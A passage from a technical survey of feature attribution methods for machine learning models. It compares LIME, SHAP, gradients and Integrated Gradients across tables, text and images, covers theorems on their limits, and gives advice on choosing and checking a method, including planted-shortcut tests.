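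This makes the mask token a much better baseline, but Steerling's attributions only partly benefit from it. They use Integrated Gradients, starting from the mask token's embedding and moving toward the real word's. The model was trained only on the two ends of this path, although Madsen and colleagues describe the whole path as consisting of states it was trained on. An embedding halfway between the mask token and "gorgeous", for example, never occurs in a text. Leave-one-out scores that replace one word at a time with the mask token would avoid this problem.

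A trained mask also means that a word is present but unknown, so a word the model can guess from its neighbours may still score close to zero, as it does with input marginalization.

The argument against ordinary text generators is weaker when whole sentences are deleted. A report missing one sentence is still a report, and these models were trained on many texts that leave something out. Deletion can still cause trouble if the next sentence begins with "she" and the deleted one contained the name. But it is a reasonable way to represent absence in existing models without retraining them, if users are content to score sentences instead of words.

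## The same six methods on tables, text and images

Most studies of attribution cover one kind of input, so it is hard to tell whether a method behaves the same way on tables, text and images. *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (Krishna, Han and colleagues, 2022) tested six methods on all three: LIME, KernelSHAP, the raw gradient, gradient times input, Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad. The study measured how much the methods agreed about the same prediction, not which one was right.

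### Six measures of agreement

Krishna and colleagues first interviewed 25 data scientists, 21 of whom often ran into disagreements between methods. All but one thought comparing the scores themselves made no sense, because LIME returns regression coefficients and SHAP returns shares of the output. The measures therefore use only the order and signs of the scores.

Suppose one method's top three columns for a loan applicant are income (+), debt (−) and age (+), while another's are debt (−), income (+) and age (−):

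| Measure | What it counts | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Feature agreement | Top features that appear in both lists | 3 of 3 |
| Sign agreement | Those that also have the same sign | 2 of 3 |
| Rank agreement | Those that have the same position | 1 of 3 |
| Signed rank agreement | Those that have the same position and sign | 0 of 3 |
| Pairwise rank agreement | Pairs of features that both methods put in the same order | 2 of 3 |
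| Rank correlation | Similarity of the two orders, from −1 to 1 | 0.5 |

### Results on the three kinds of input

Krishna and colleagues used two tables, German Credit and COMPAS. COMPAS describes 4,937 criminal defendants in seven columns and labels each as a high or low risk of reoffending. On each table, they trained a logistic regression, a neural network, a random forest and gradient-boosted trees. They explained the tree models with only LIME and KernelSHAP, because gradient-based methods don't work on them. For text, they trained an LSTM, a network that reads words in sequence, to sort news sentences into four topics. For images, they explained ResNet-18's predictions for 1,449 photographs.

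They increased the number of samples until the scores stopped changing much, and on COMPAS they computed exact Shapley values, so random sampling error should explain little of the disagreement.

| Input | Features | Result |
|---|---|---|
| COMPAS, neural network | 7 columns | 10 of 15 pairs of methods had negative rank correlations for some defendants |
| News sentences | About 44 words | Rank agreement was below 0.1 for most pairs |
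| Photographs, by superpixel | A few segments | LIME and KernelSHAP had a rank correlation of 0.90 |
| Photographs, by pixel | Tens of thousands of pixels | Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad had a rank correlation of 0.001 |

Superpixels are patches of pixels that belong together. Here they were the outlines that people had drawn around objects in the photographs.

On tables, the raw gradient consistently agreed with SmoothGrad, and gradient times input agreed with Integrated Gradients, but methods from different pairs disagreed strongly. Disagreement was stronger on German Credit than on COMPAS, and at least as strong for the neural network as for logistic regression. On news text, all four gradient methods correlated better with one another than with LIME or KernelSHAP.

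### Number and size of features

Krishna and colleagues suggest that disagreement may worsen as the number of features grows. This is hard to judge from their measures, because the agreement expected by chance also depends on the number of features. On COMPAS they compared the top five of seven columns. Two random rankings share 71 per cent of their top five on average, and always share at least 60 per cent. For news they compared the top 11 of about 44 words, where the chance level is 25 per cent. Rank agreement by chance is about 0.14 on COMPAS and 0.02 on news, so a value just under 0.1 would be below chance on COMPAS but several times the chance level on news.

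The image results are even harder to compare. In a photograph with one object and a background, two rankings of the segments are either identical or reversed, so an average correlation of 0.90 would mean the same order in 95 per cent of such photographs. LIME and KernelSHAP are also likely to agree because both remove whole segments and fit a linear regression. Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad disagreed strongly even on tables, which have no pixels. So the gap between 0.90 and 0.001 reflects the choice of methods as well as the size of the features. Adding up the gradient methods' pixel scores within each segment and comparing the totals with LIME's scores would separate these two effects.

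Feature size seems to matter in its own right. *A Super-pixel-based Approach to the Stable Interpretation of Neural Networks* (2024) used the same attribution method to compare saliency maps from two networks. Grouping the pixels made the maps much more alike. In *Let's Agree to Disagree* (2024), a study of models that summarise news articles, dividing the articles into segments raised the agreement between methods. Some of that increase may be due to chance, since overlap is more likely when there are fewer features.

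Grouping features can also remove a real cause of disagreement between methods. For example, leave-one-out and Shapley values give different scores for the guarantor function at (1, 1), but both give a score of 1 if the two inputs count as a single feature. *Tackling the XAI Disagreement Problem with Adaptive Feature Grouping* proposes choosing groups to reduce disagreement. Grouping makes the explanation less specific, as with the columns of a credit model.

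### Newer comparisons

Most later studies have looked at only one kind of input. *XALIGN* (2026) compared TreeSHAP, KernelSHAP and LIME on German Credit. The three methods showed similar patterns for loan duration, credit amount and checking account status, but the direction or size of the effect sometimes differed between methods for the same range of values.

*When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations* (2026) found that LIME's scores varied 2.5 to 4.6 times as much as SHAP's across repeated runs. Changing the random seed altered LIME's ranking of the columns more than splitting the age column into bins with the seed fixed. Anyone comparing LIME with another method should therefore first measure how much LIME's own results vary between runs.

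On images, *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) mapped where methods agreed on malaria-infected blood smears. For one network, Grad-CAM and its relative Score-CAM agreed on the centre of the parasite and disagreed near its edge. The map of agreement between Integrated Gradients and SHAP looked like salt-and-pepper noise. This fits the near-zero correlations that Krishna and colleagues found between pixel rankings.

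Krishna and colleagues found LIME the closest to the other methods on both tables and text, but in the study of news summaries it had the lowest rank agreement with the others.

### How practitioners choose between explanations

Krishna and colleagues also showed 25 researchers and engineers pairs of explanations for COMPAS defendants. For each pair of methods, the study used the defendant for whom the two rankings agreed best. In 68 per cent of their answers, the participants still said the explanations mostly or completely disagreed.

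When participants saw a disagreement, they chose KernelSHAP 66.7 per cent of the time it was an option, and gradient times input only 7 per cent. About a third of the reasons they gave concerned a method's theory or how recent its paper was. Another third were that an explanation matched the participant's intuition, which tests plausibility rather than faithfulness. Of the 14 participants who had encountered such disagreements in their own work, only two said they would measure faithfulness or something similar.

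### Eight methods as local approximations

Much of the disagreement follows from how the methods work. Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju (2022), in *Which Explanation Should I Choose?*, show that eight methods all solve the same problem, which is to find the simple model g that best imitates the model f around an input x:

g* = the g that minimises E[ ℓ(f, g, x, ξ) ]

Here ξ is random noise that turns x into a nearby input, and the loss ℓ measures how badly g approximates f there. In all eight methods g is linear, and its weights are the attribution. The methods differ only in the loss and the neighbourhood, which is the set of inputs that the noise produces.

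| Method | Neighbourhood of x | g has to match |
|---|---|---|
| Raw gradient | x plus vanishingly small noise | The gradient of f |
| SmoothGrad | x plus Gaussian noise | The gradient of f |
| C-LIME, a version of LIME for continuous inputs | x plus Gaussian noise | The output of f |
| Gradient times input | x scaled by a factor just below 1 | The gradient of f |
| Integrated Gradients | x scaled by factors from 0 to 1 | The gradient of f |
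| Leave-one-out | x with one feature set to zero | The output of f |
| LIME | x with random features set to zero, closer copies weighted more | The output of f |
| KernelSHAP | The same, with Shapley weights | The output of f |

SmoothGrad illustrates why this scheme works. Because g is linear, it has the same gradient everywhere, so one gradient must approximate the different gradients at many noisy copies of the input. The mean of those gradients gives the smallest average squared error, and SmoothGrad computes exactly that mean. Grad-CAM, guided backpropagation and DeepLIFT do not fit the scheme.

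The scheme explains why the two pairs of methods agreed on tables. The raw gradient and SmoothGrad both add noise to x, while gradient times input and Integrated Gradients both scale x towards zero. The scheme explains less about the results on news text, where the gradient methods formed a single group.

The guarantor function min(1, x₁ + x₂) shows how much the neighbourhood matters. At (0.8, 0.4), with a baseline of (0, 0), four methods give four different answers:

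| Method | Points it uses | Scores at (1, 1) | Scores at (0.8, 0.4) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | The input | 0 and 0 | 0 and 0 |
| Leave-one-out | The input, and copies with one feature at zero | 0 and 0 | 0.6 and 0.2 |
| Integrated Gradients | The straight line from the baseline | 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.67 and 0.33 |
| Shapley values | Every combination of present and absent features | 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.7 and 0.3 |

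None of these is a miscalculation. Sarpong and Commey argue that disagreement between two methods is informative only when they share a value function, baseline, path and distribution of perturbed inputs. Few pairs in the six-method experiment meet that condition.

### No free lunch

Han and colleagues prove that no explanation can be accurate in every neighbourhood. Let d be the smallest worst-case error over all inputs that any simple model g can achieve when approximating f, the model being explained. However well an explanation fits f in one neighbourhood, its error is at least d in some other neighbourhood.

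For the guarantor function, with inputs between 0 and 1, the best linear model is (x₁ + x₂)/2 + 0.25, which is never off by more than 0.25. So d is 0.25 if we measure error as the absolute difference. The gradient at (1, 1) describes a flat function with the value 1, which is exactly right nearby but off by 1 at (0, 0). If f is itself linear, d is zero and a single explanation can be right everywhere.

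The theorem doesn't tell a user which neighbourhood to care about. To help with the choice, Han and colleagues add a requirement: when f is linear, the explanation should recover its weights. Their advice depends on the type of input:

- For continuous inputs, use the raw gradient, SmoothGrad or C-LIME. Integrated Gradients and gradient times input also qualify if the user leaves out the final multiplication by the input.
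- For binary inputs, use LIME, KernelSHAP or leave-one-out, because gradients mean nothing there.
- For discrete inputs with more than two values, none of the eight methods is suitable, and a new one is needed.

One reason for the first rule is that switching a feature on and off can miss how the output changes in between. For example, sin(πx) is zero at both x = 0 and x = 1, so all the binary methods give x a score of zero, even though the output changes quickly around x = 1.

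The requirement is open to question. For f = 3x at x = 2, the raw gradient gives 3 and Integrated Gradients gives 6. Han and colleagues count only the 3 as a success, but 6 is the right answer to how much x contributed. The raw gradient also passes their test even though it gives zero to both guarantors. Their advice therefore works better for measuring how sensitive the output is to each input than for measuring how much each input contributed to it.

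Their experiments show the same divide. On data about life expectancy in different countries, they perturbed the features that each method ranked lowest, which should hardly change the prediction. LIME, KernelSHAP, leave-one-out, Integrated Gradients and gradient times input did best when they set those features to zero, while SmoothGrad and the raw gradient did best when they added Gaussian noise. As with removal operators for text, methods did best when the test perturbed inputs the same way as the method.

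### What complete and linear methods cannot reveal

Under the no-free-lunch theorem, an explanation might fail only far from the input. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves that a large class of methods can fail very close to it. The result covers every method that is both complete and linear. A method is complete if its scores add up to the change in output from the baseline. It is linear if, when the model is a sum of separate functions, one per feature, each feature gets the score it would get if its function were the whole model. SHAP and Integrated Gradients meet both conditions.

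Suppose a credit model uses only income. It scores an applicant who earns 60,000 at 0.5 and a baseline applicant who earns 20,000 at 0.2. Any method that satisfies completeness must then give income an attribution of 0.3. In one model, the output rises steadily with income, so a pay rise would help the applicant. In another, the output climbs to 0.7 at 50,000 and then falls, so a pay rise would hurt. Both models produce the same attribution, so a reader can't tell from it which one made the decision.

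The theorem generalises this. A user looks at the attribution and decides whether the model has some local behaviour, such as rising with income. Sensitivity is the probability of recognising the behaviour when it is there, and specificity is the probability of recognising that it isn't, both for the least favourable model. Then

specificity + sensitivity ≤ 1

A coin toss achieves 0.5 + 0.5. The proof requires a baseline that includes values outside the small range, and a class of models flexible enough to vary freely there, such as ReLU networks. The problem arises without any retraining, unlike the instability that Caraker and colleagues found with correlated columns.

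Worst cases may be rare, so Bilodeau and colleagues also tested the methods on networks trained on five tables and three sets of small images. They changed a feature by up to 10 per cent of its range and checked whether each method could answer two questions. The first was whether raising the feature would increase the output more than lowering it. The second was whether changing the feature would make the output vary more than changing 80 per cent of the other features would. SHAP and Integrated Gradients were close to guessing in almost every test. On tables, the raw gradient, SmoothGrad and LIME were sometimes much better. On images, every method was close to guessing, but the test changed one pixel at a time, and few people ask how a single pixel in a photograph affects the output.

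Despite the theorem, most methods describe linear models correctly, and the raw gradient reliably shows whether the output responds to a small enough change. SHAP also still divides an output correctly relative to its baseline, but it is a mistake to read a positive score as a reason to increase the feature.

A user can also skip the attribution and query the model directly. Suppose the output never changes faster than the input, and we want to detect a change of 0.01 in the output when a feature moves by up to 0.05. By Bilodeau and colleagues' formula, each random query detects the change with a probability of at least 0.4, so five queries detect it at least 92 per cent of the time (1 − 0.6⁵ = 0.92). For ten features at once, the probability per query falls to 0.4¹⁰, or about 0.0001, and a 90 per cent chance of detection takes roughly 20,000 queries. Direct querying is therefore practical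 for a few columns or a watermark, but not for every pixel in a photograph.

### Explanations of simple and complex models

*When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2026), first circulated in August 2025, makes a broader argument that also covers the raw gradient. It starts from what the user already knows about the model, such as that it is a decision tree. The prediction rules out every tree that gives a different output for this input. The explanation is informative if it narrows down what the remaining trees could predict on other inputs, at least for some random samples of inputs.

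| Method | Not informative for | Informative for |
|---|---|---|
| Raw gradient | All differentiable functions, even if their slopes are limited | Functions whose slopes are limited and can't change quickly |
| SHAP | Decision trees of any depth | Trees with a known maximum depth |

The function x + 0.001 sin(5000x) shows the problem with gradients. It never differs from the straight line x by more than 0.001, but its slope swings between −4 and 6. The slope at one point therefore gives almost no information about the output a short distance away. This is compatible with the result of Bilodeau and colleagues, because the gradient is still accurate for small enough changes. But a user who doesn't know how quickly the slope can change can't tell how small those changes must be.

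For SHAP, the negative result holds even when the model is a sum of separate trees, one per column. SHAP then recovers each column's contribution exactly, but a deep tree can still output anything at other values of its column. Explaining any finite number of additional predictions doesn't change this.

These results set a strict standard, since they cover only what a user can rule out with certainty. Günther and colleagues leave probable conclusions to future work and prove their results only for tables. The positive results are also weak. An ensemble of 1,000 trees with a depth of 10 is equivalent to one tree with a depth of at most 10,000, so its SHAP values count as informative, but they may rule out very little.

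Günther and colleagues still consider explanations helpful for exploring data and finding bugs, where an occasional wrong conclusion does little harm. For decisions about loans or medical care, they recommend giving people information about the model's simplicity or robustness along with the explanation.

### A defence from scientific practice

Oh (2024), in *In Defence of Post-hoc Explainability*, accepts that attributions only approximate a model but argues that they can still produce scientific knowledge. Scientists often learn from simplified models that are false in known ways. Oh argues that researchers should use attributions similarly, by stating the limits of an explanation, using it to form a hypothesis, and testing that hypothesis against the world.

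The main example is Klein and colleagues' study of pancreatic tissue from people with type 2 diabetes. Attributions for their best model were concentrated on alpha cells, delta cells and nerve tissue, rather than on the beta cells that most theories of the disease emphasise. The researchers then measured the tissue directly. After adjusting for age, sex and body mass index, they found that clusters of hormone-producing cells lay significantly closer to fat cells in patients with diabetes.

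The measurements would stand even if the heatmaps had been unfaithful. This strengthens the defence, but it also means the defence doesn't show that attributions suggest true hypotheses more often than an expert's guess would. Oh acknowledges relying on a single case study and not making the idea of stated limits measurable. The defence also assumes that someone can run the follow-up test. A laboratory can measure more tissue, and a lender can query its own model, but a refused applicant usually has only the explanation.

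## Choosing and checking a method for a given model

People often choose an attribution method because it is easy to run. Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, asked 34 researchers and practitioners about a recent project in which they had explained a model. Of these, 52.9 per cent gave ease of implementation or good documentation as a reason for their choice of method, 47.1 per cent gave popularity, and only 29.4 per cent gave rigorous research backing. Nearly a quarter had not known which method to choose, and 44.1 per cent had not known how to check an explanation's quality. The sample is small (29.4 per cent is ten people), and people who found explanations useful may have been more willing to take part. But the respondents mentioned feature attribution 24 times and named 16 different methods, so there is hardly a common practice to follow.

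A method's reputation is also a poor guide. In a benchmark on tables, *AGOP-IxG* (2026) found that no attribution method was best in every setting. It is safer to choose a method based on the question and the model.

### Five decisions, in order

1. State the question. "How sensitive is the score to income?" calls for a gradient. "What happens without the income column?" calls for a leave-one-out score. "How much of the gap between this applicant and an approved one comes from income?" calls for Shapley values or Integrated Gradients. "Would another 5,000 of income have changed the decision?" needs no attribution, only a second run of the model.
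2. List the available access. Gradients and relevance propagation need the model's weights. LIME, KernelSHAP and ContextCite need only its output probabilities. If a language model returns only text, the evidence is limited to how its answers change.
3. Pick features that a person could check or act on, such as groups of related columns, regions of an image or whole sentences. Larger features also need fewer model runs. Their type matters as well, since gradients suit continuous inputs and removal suits features that are either present or absent.
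4. Find a removal operator that the model met in training, or at least copes with. A quick test is to remove half the features at random from a few hundred inputs. If an image classifier starts to see crossword puzzles everywhere, the operator is unsuitable.
5. Fit the method to the compute budget. On text classifiers, Bastings, Ebert and colleagues (2021), in *Will You Find These Shortcuts?*, found that LIME improved when they raised the number of perturbed copies from 100 to 1,000, but hardly improved again at 3,000. Integrated Gradients gained little from 1,000 steps instead of 100. Beyond such a point, extra runs are more useful for checking the result.

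### Testing a suspected feature directly

Anyone who already suspects that a model relies on a particular feature should change that feature and rerun the model. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) did this in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* to find out whether a network relied on a hospital tag printed on X-rays. They added the tag to untagged images that the network had not assigned to the class associated with the tag, then counted how many predictions switched to that class. They considered the network to be relying on the tag if more than 85 per cent switched, and normal if fewer than 10 per cent did. The test takes two runs per image and needs neither access to the weights nor a baseline.

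A direct test can take fewer model runs than an explanation. For KernelSHAP on tables, Bilodeau and colleagues used 500 sets of columns and 100 background rows, which takes 50,000 model runs per explanation. The direct test for ten features at once needs about 20,000 runs under their assumptions about the model.

The change to the input should match the question. Someone studying a credit model can change the income field alone, but someone advising an applicant also has to recalculate the debt-to-income ratio.

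Attribution is more useful when nobody suspects a particular feature, or when there are too many suspected features to test one by one. It then provides a shortlist of features to test directly.

### Seven models

The studies described so far used different models, data and tests, so the choices in this table rest partly on judgement. The last column gives the number of model runs needed for one explanation, with the first choice listed before the fallback.

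| Model | First choice | Fallback | Main risk | Approximate model calls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient-boosted trees | TreeSHAP with chosen reference rows | Exact Shapley values for groups of columns | Unsuitable reference rows, correlated columns | None, as it reads the trees directly; 64 per reference row for six groups |
| Tabular foundation model, 8 columns | Shapley values, dropping columns from the table | Leaving out one column at a time | Other columns take over from the missing one | 2,000; 70 |
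| ResNet | Grad-CAM | Integrated Gradients with training images as baselines | Coarse heatmap, saturation | 1 forward and part of 1 backward; 500 of each |
| Vision transformer | LIME with dropped patch tokens | Leave-one-out with dropped patch tokens | Patches that can substitute for each other | 1,000; 197 |
| Fine-tuned BERT classifier | Leave-one-out with the mask token, after masked fine-tuning | Size of the gradient | Words that can substitute for each other | 1 per token; 1 forward and 1 backward |
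| Open-weight language model | ContextCite on sentences | AttnLRP on the difference between two tokens | Repeated facts, answers that rest on earlier reasoning | 32 or more; 1 forward and 1 backward |
| Language model behind an interface | LIME on newly generated answers | ESCI | Answers that vary from run to run | Up to 1,000; 20,000 once for all prompts |

TreeSHAP is exact for gradient-boosted trees, so it has no sampling error. One version compares the applicant with reference rows that the user supplies, so a lender can use approved applicants as the reference. Sarpong and Commey recommend the marginal values this version produces as the default for trees, with a discussion of conditional values where columns are linked by definition, as income and debt-to-income ratio are. A lender that wants a feature ranking to stay stable after retraining has to average it over several retrained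 models.

With a tabular foundation model, one can remove a feature by deleting its column from the whole table and running the model again, because the labelled rows are part of the input. Rundel, Kobialka and colleagues (2024) used this in *Interpretable Machine Learning for TabPFN* to compute Shapley and leave-one-out scores without retraining. The smaller table is an ordinary input, but the model can now get the missing information from other columns. If the debt ratio nearly determines income, deleting income will hardly change the prediction. KernelSHAP on the full table is a better choice for measuring how the model responds to the number in the income field.

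The number of passes needed rises quickly with the number of columns. Eight columns form 256 possible tables, and Olsen and Christensen note that TabPFN averages eight passes per prediction by default, so eight columns need about 2,000 passes. Twenty columns would need more than eight million, although each pass can predict many rows at once. *Real-Time Explanations for Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) tries to avoid this by training a tabular foundation model to produce Shapley-style scores along with its predictions.

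Comparing these scores with those from a model that needs less compute is a weak check. *Tabular foundation models for the estimation of probabilistic quasar photometric redshifts* (2026) compared TabPFN's ranking with TreeSHAP's for another model and found three measurements in the top six of both. This overlap is weak evidence that either explanation is correct. In *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (2026), models of different classes often ranked the features differently even though they predicted equally well, while models of the same class trained on the same data ranked them identically. A disagreement between TabPFN and a tree model may therefore reflect a real difference between the models rather than an error in either explanation.

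There is no good way to remove part of a photograph for a standard ResNet, because black and grey patches both disrupt its predictions. Grad-CAM is a sensible start because it removes nothing, distinguishes between classes and takes less than two passes. Integrated Gradients gives finer detail but needs a baseline. Sarpong and Commey consider a black baseline almost always wrong for images and prefer a blurred or average one. A blurred baseline gives smooth areas too little importance, so averaging over training images seems safer. For testing a single region of the photograph, layer masking disrupts the predictions less than a grey square does.

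The opposite is true for a vision transformer, because dropping patch tokens hardly disturbs it. LIME can then remove many patches at a time, which matters when several patches show the same fur. Leave-one-out needs only 197 runs for 196 patches, but it can score all the fur patches near zero because it removes only one patch at a time. Grad-CAM takes even less compute, but it ranked first on one transformer and performed poorly on another used on chest X-rays.

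If the developer can still train a BERT classifier, leave-one-out scores with the mask token are reasonably faithful after masked fine-tuning, and their sign shows whether a word supports or opposes the label. They take little compute, at about 20 model runs for a short film review and 200 for a long one. Recalculating the scores after removing the top word helps to find other words that can take its place. If the classifier is already in use, the size of the gradient is a good way to look for single words that decide the label, but it doesn't show which label they favour.

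The recommendations in the two language-model rows are the least settled. With an open-weight model, ContextCite suits general questions about where an answer came from. AttnLRP is better for a narrow question, such as why the model wrote a comma instead of "and". If the answer follows a long chain of reasoning, indirect effects, which CAGE adds up, may matter more than direct ones.

When a model can be reached only through an interface, ContextCite still works if the interface returns the probability of a supplied answer, so this is the first thing to find out. If it doesn't, generating several answers to the unaltered prompt shows how much the answers vary by chance. LIME comes first in the table because it was more faithful than ESCI, whose main advantage is that it needs fewer queries.

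### Cheap checks

There is no standard way to check an explanation. In *Unifying VXAI*, Dembinsky, Lucieri and colleagues (2026) reviewed 362 publications on the subject and sorted their measures into 41 groups. They also warn against judging heatmaps by eye, because a heatmap that highlights the right object may still come from an unfaithful method that hides the model's reliance on the background.

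The easiest check is to repeat the calculation with another random seed. It should come first, because if the top features change, differences in any later check could be due to chance. Using more samples usually fixes this. The second check is to repeat the calculation with another baseline or set of background rows. A change in this check is not an error, but anyone reporting a conclusion that holds for only one baseline has to name that baseline.

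The remaining checks test faithfulness. Removing the top-ranked features should change the output more than removing random sets of the same size, and this should still hold with a different way of removing features. If it doesn't, the first result may have come from how the features were removed. For a method that uses a network's internal layers, randomising the weights can also show whether its heatmaps depend on what the network learned.

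When two methods seem to disagree, Sarpong and Commey suggest investigating in a fixed order. The first step is to check that both methods explain the same output and score the same features. The next is to compare their baselines and their definitions of absence, and to measure each method's approximation error against a run with a much larger budget. The methods really disagree only if all of this matches.

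### Planted shortcuts in text

All these checks lack a correct answer to compare with. A planted shortcut supplies one. Bastings and colleagues put artificial tokens into film reviews and online comments so that the tokens determined the label, and then tested whether attribution methods found them:

1. Choose a type of shortcut. In the simplest, one token decides the label. In another, that token counts only if a second one is present. In the third, the order of two tokens decides.
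2. Insert the shortcut into copies of some training texts, set their labels accordingly and add them to the original data. The enlarged datasets were 20 per cent bigger.
3. Train one model on the enlarged data and another on the original data.
4. Test both on new texts that all contain the shortcut. The first model should be almost always right and the second no better than chance.
5. Compute attributions for the first model and count how many of the shortcut's tokens come top.

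The fourth step is to verify that the model uses the shortcut. In the experiments, models trained with shortcuts were right at least 99.7 per cent of the time, while those trained without them were right 50 per cent of the time. For the two-token shortcuts, Bastings and colleagues also put single shortcut tokens into ordinary reviews without changing the labels, so that a token alone would not mark a text as artificial.

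The table shows the share of shortcut tokens found on SST-2 for BERT and an LSTM. For a two-token shortcut, a share of 0.5 can mean that a method always finds one token and misses the other.

| Method | BERT, one token | BERT, two tokens together | BERT, ordered pair | LSTM, one token | LSTM, two tokens together | LSTM, ordered pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Size of the gradient | 0.99 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.95 | 0.50 | 0.51 |
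| Gradient times embedding | 0.29 | 0.58 | 0.31 | 1.00 | 0.76 | 0.92 |
| Integrated Gradients, mask or unknown-word baseline | 0.71 | 0.58 | 0.71 | 1.00 | 0.87 | 0.71 |
| LIME, unknown-word token, 3,000 copies | 0.98 | 0.88 | 0.77 | 1.00 | 0.84 | 0.85 |

The best method for BERT is among the worst for the LSTM. Small choices in how a method is set up matter just as much. The size of a gradient here is the square root of the sum of its squared derivatives. Averaging the derivatives instead, which lets positive and negative ones cancel, cut the share for BERT to between 0.34 and 0.46 across all the datasets. LIME also worked better on BERT in almost every setting when it replaced words with the unknown-word token rather than the mask token, probably because ordinary fine-tuning includes the unknown-word token but not the mask token.

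A method that finds one kind of shortcut may miss another. Gradient times embedding always found the single token in the LSTM, but on long reviews it found only 35 per cent of the tokens that had to occur together. A developer should therefore plant the kind of shortcut that seems likely in the real data. These results come from one training run per model, and a token that decides the label is easier to find than a word that only influences it. The model with the planted shortcut is a retrained copy, so the test can help a developer choose a method but can't show that a particular explanation of the deployed model is correct.

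### A white marker in photographs

The same test works for images. *Introduction to Computer Vision* (Birchfield, 2026), a textbook whose text an AI model wrote, describes a small convolutional network that learned to tell cats from cars. A second network learned from the same photographs, but every photograph of a car had a white square of 5 by 5 pixels in its top left corner.

The second network was 98.0 per cent accurate on test images with the square, but only 63.0 per cent accurate without it. The first network was 86.5 per cent accurate without the square. These figures reveal the shortcut without a heatmap. The next table shows how often a heatmap's highest point fell within the square's 25 pixels.

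| Network and test images | Raw gradient | Grad-CAM |
|---|---|---|
| Trained without the square, tested with it | 0% | 0% |
| Trained with the square, tested with it | 96% | 100% |
| Trained with the square, tested without it | 56% | 92% |

The first row is a control, showing that neither method highlights a white square just because it is there. The last row has no square to highlight, but the network may be treating its absence as evidence for "cat". Grad-CAM pointed to the corner much more often than the raw gradient did. Both were far above chance, since the 25 pixels are only 2.4 per cent of the image. This test used one small network on one easy task, so it doesn't establish that Grad-CAM is generally the better detector.

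Birchfield also knew which corner to check. Adebayo and colleagues studied whether saliency methods help users who do not know where to look. They added a tag, a striped pattern or a blurred background to X-rays and dog photographs, and tested the raw gradient, SmoothGrad, Integrated Gradients and guided backpropagation, but not Grad-CAM. The methods could reveal a visible signal when the image contained it and the user was looking for it. They did less well with the blur, and sometimes highlighted a signal that the network did not use. On images without the signal, they did not reliably reveal that the network relied on it.

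In an experiment with 200 people, SmoothGrad heatmaps did not help participants detect a faulty dog classifier, even when they were told which signals to look for. However, *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) used a different measure and concluded that some explanation methods may detect unknown shortcuts. Until that is clearer, clean-looking heatmaps are not evidence that a model has no shortcuts.

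### Ten things to report

Sarpong and Commey propose a ten-item checklist for anyone who publishes or relies on attributions. They do not present it as an agreed standard. The right-hand column summarizes their worked example, a credit model explained with TreeSHAP.

| What to report | Example |
|---|---|
| 1. The model and the output explained | Boosted trees, probability of default for one applicant |
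| 2. The features and how scores are displayed | 14 columns |
| 3. The baseline or reference data | 1,000 rows from the training data |
| 4. What "absent" means | Marginal values |
| 5. The path or sampling scheme | Exact TreeSHAP |
| 6. Properties the method has or lacks | Completeness, consistency and others |
| 7. Approximation error, samples and seeds | None, as the calculation is exact |
| 8. A randomisation test | Similarity to scores from random weights below 0.1 |
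| 9. Measures of faithfulness and stability | Error of 0.012 in predicting the effect of small random changes |
| 10. Known weaknesses in this setting | Income and debt-to-income ratio have a correlation of 0.71 |

The first five items would settle many apparent disagreements by showing when two studies have computed different quantities. The ninth item, which requires at least one measure of faithfulness and one of stability, is weaker, and the credit example gives only a measure of faithfulness. The results for random features and for a second removal operator also belong in the report.
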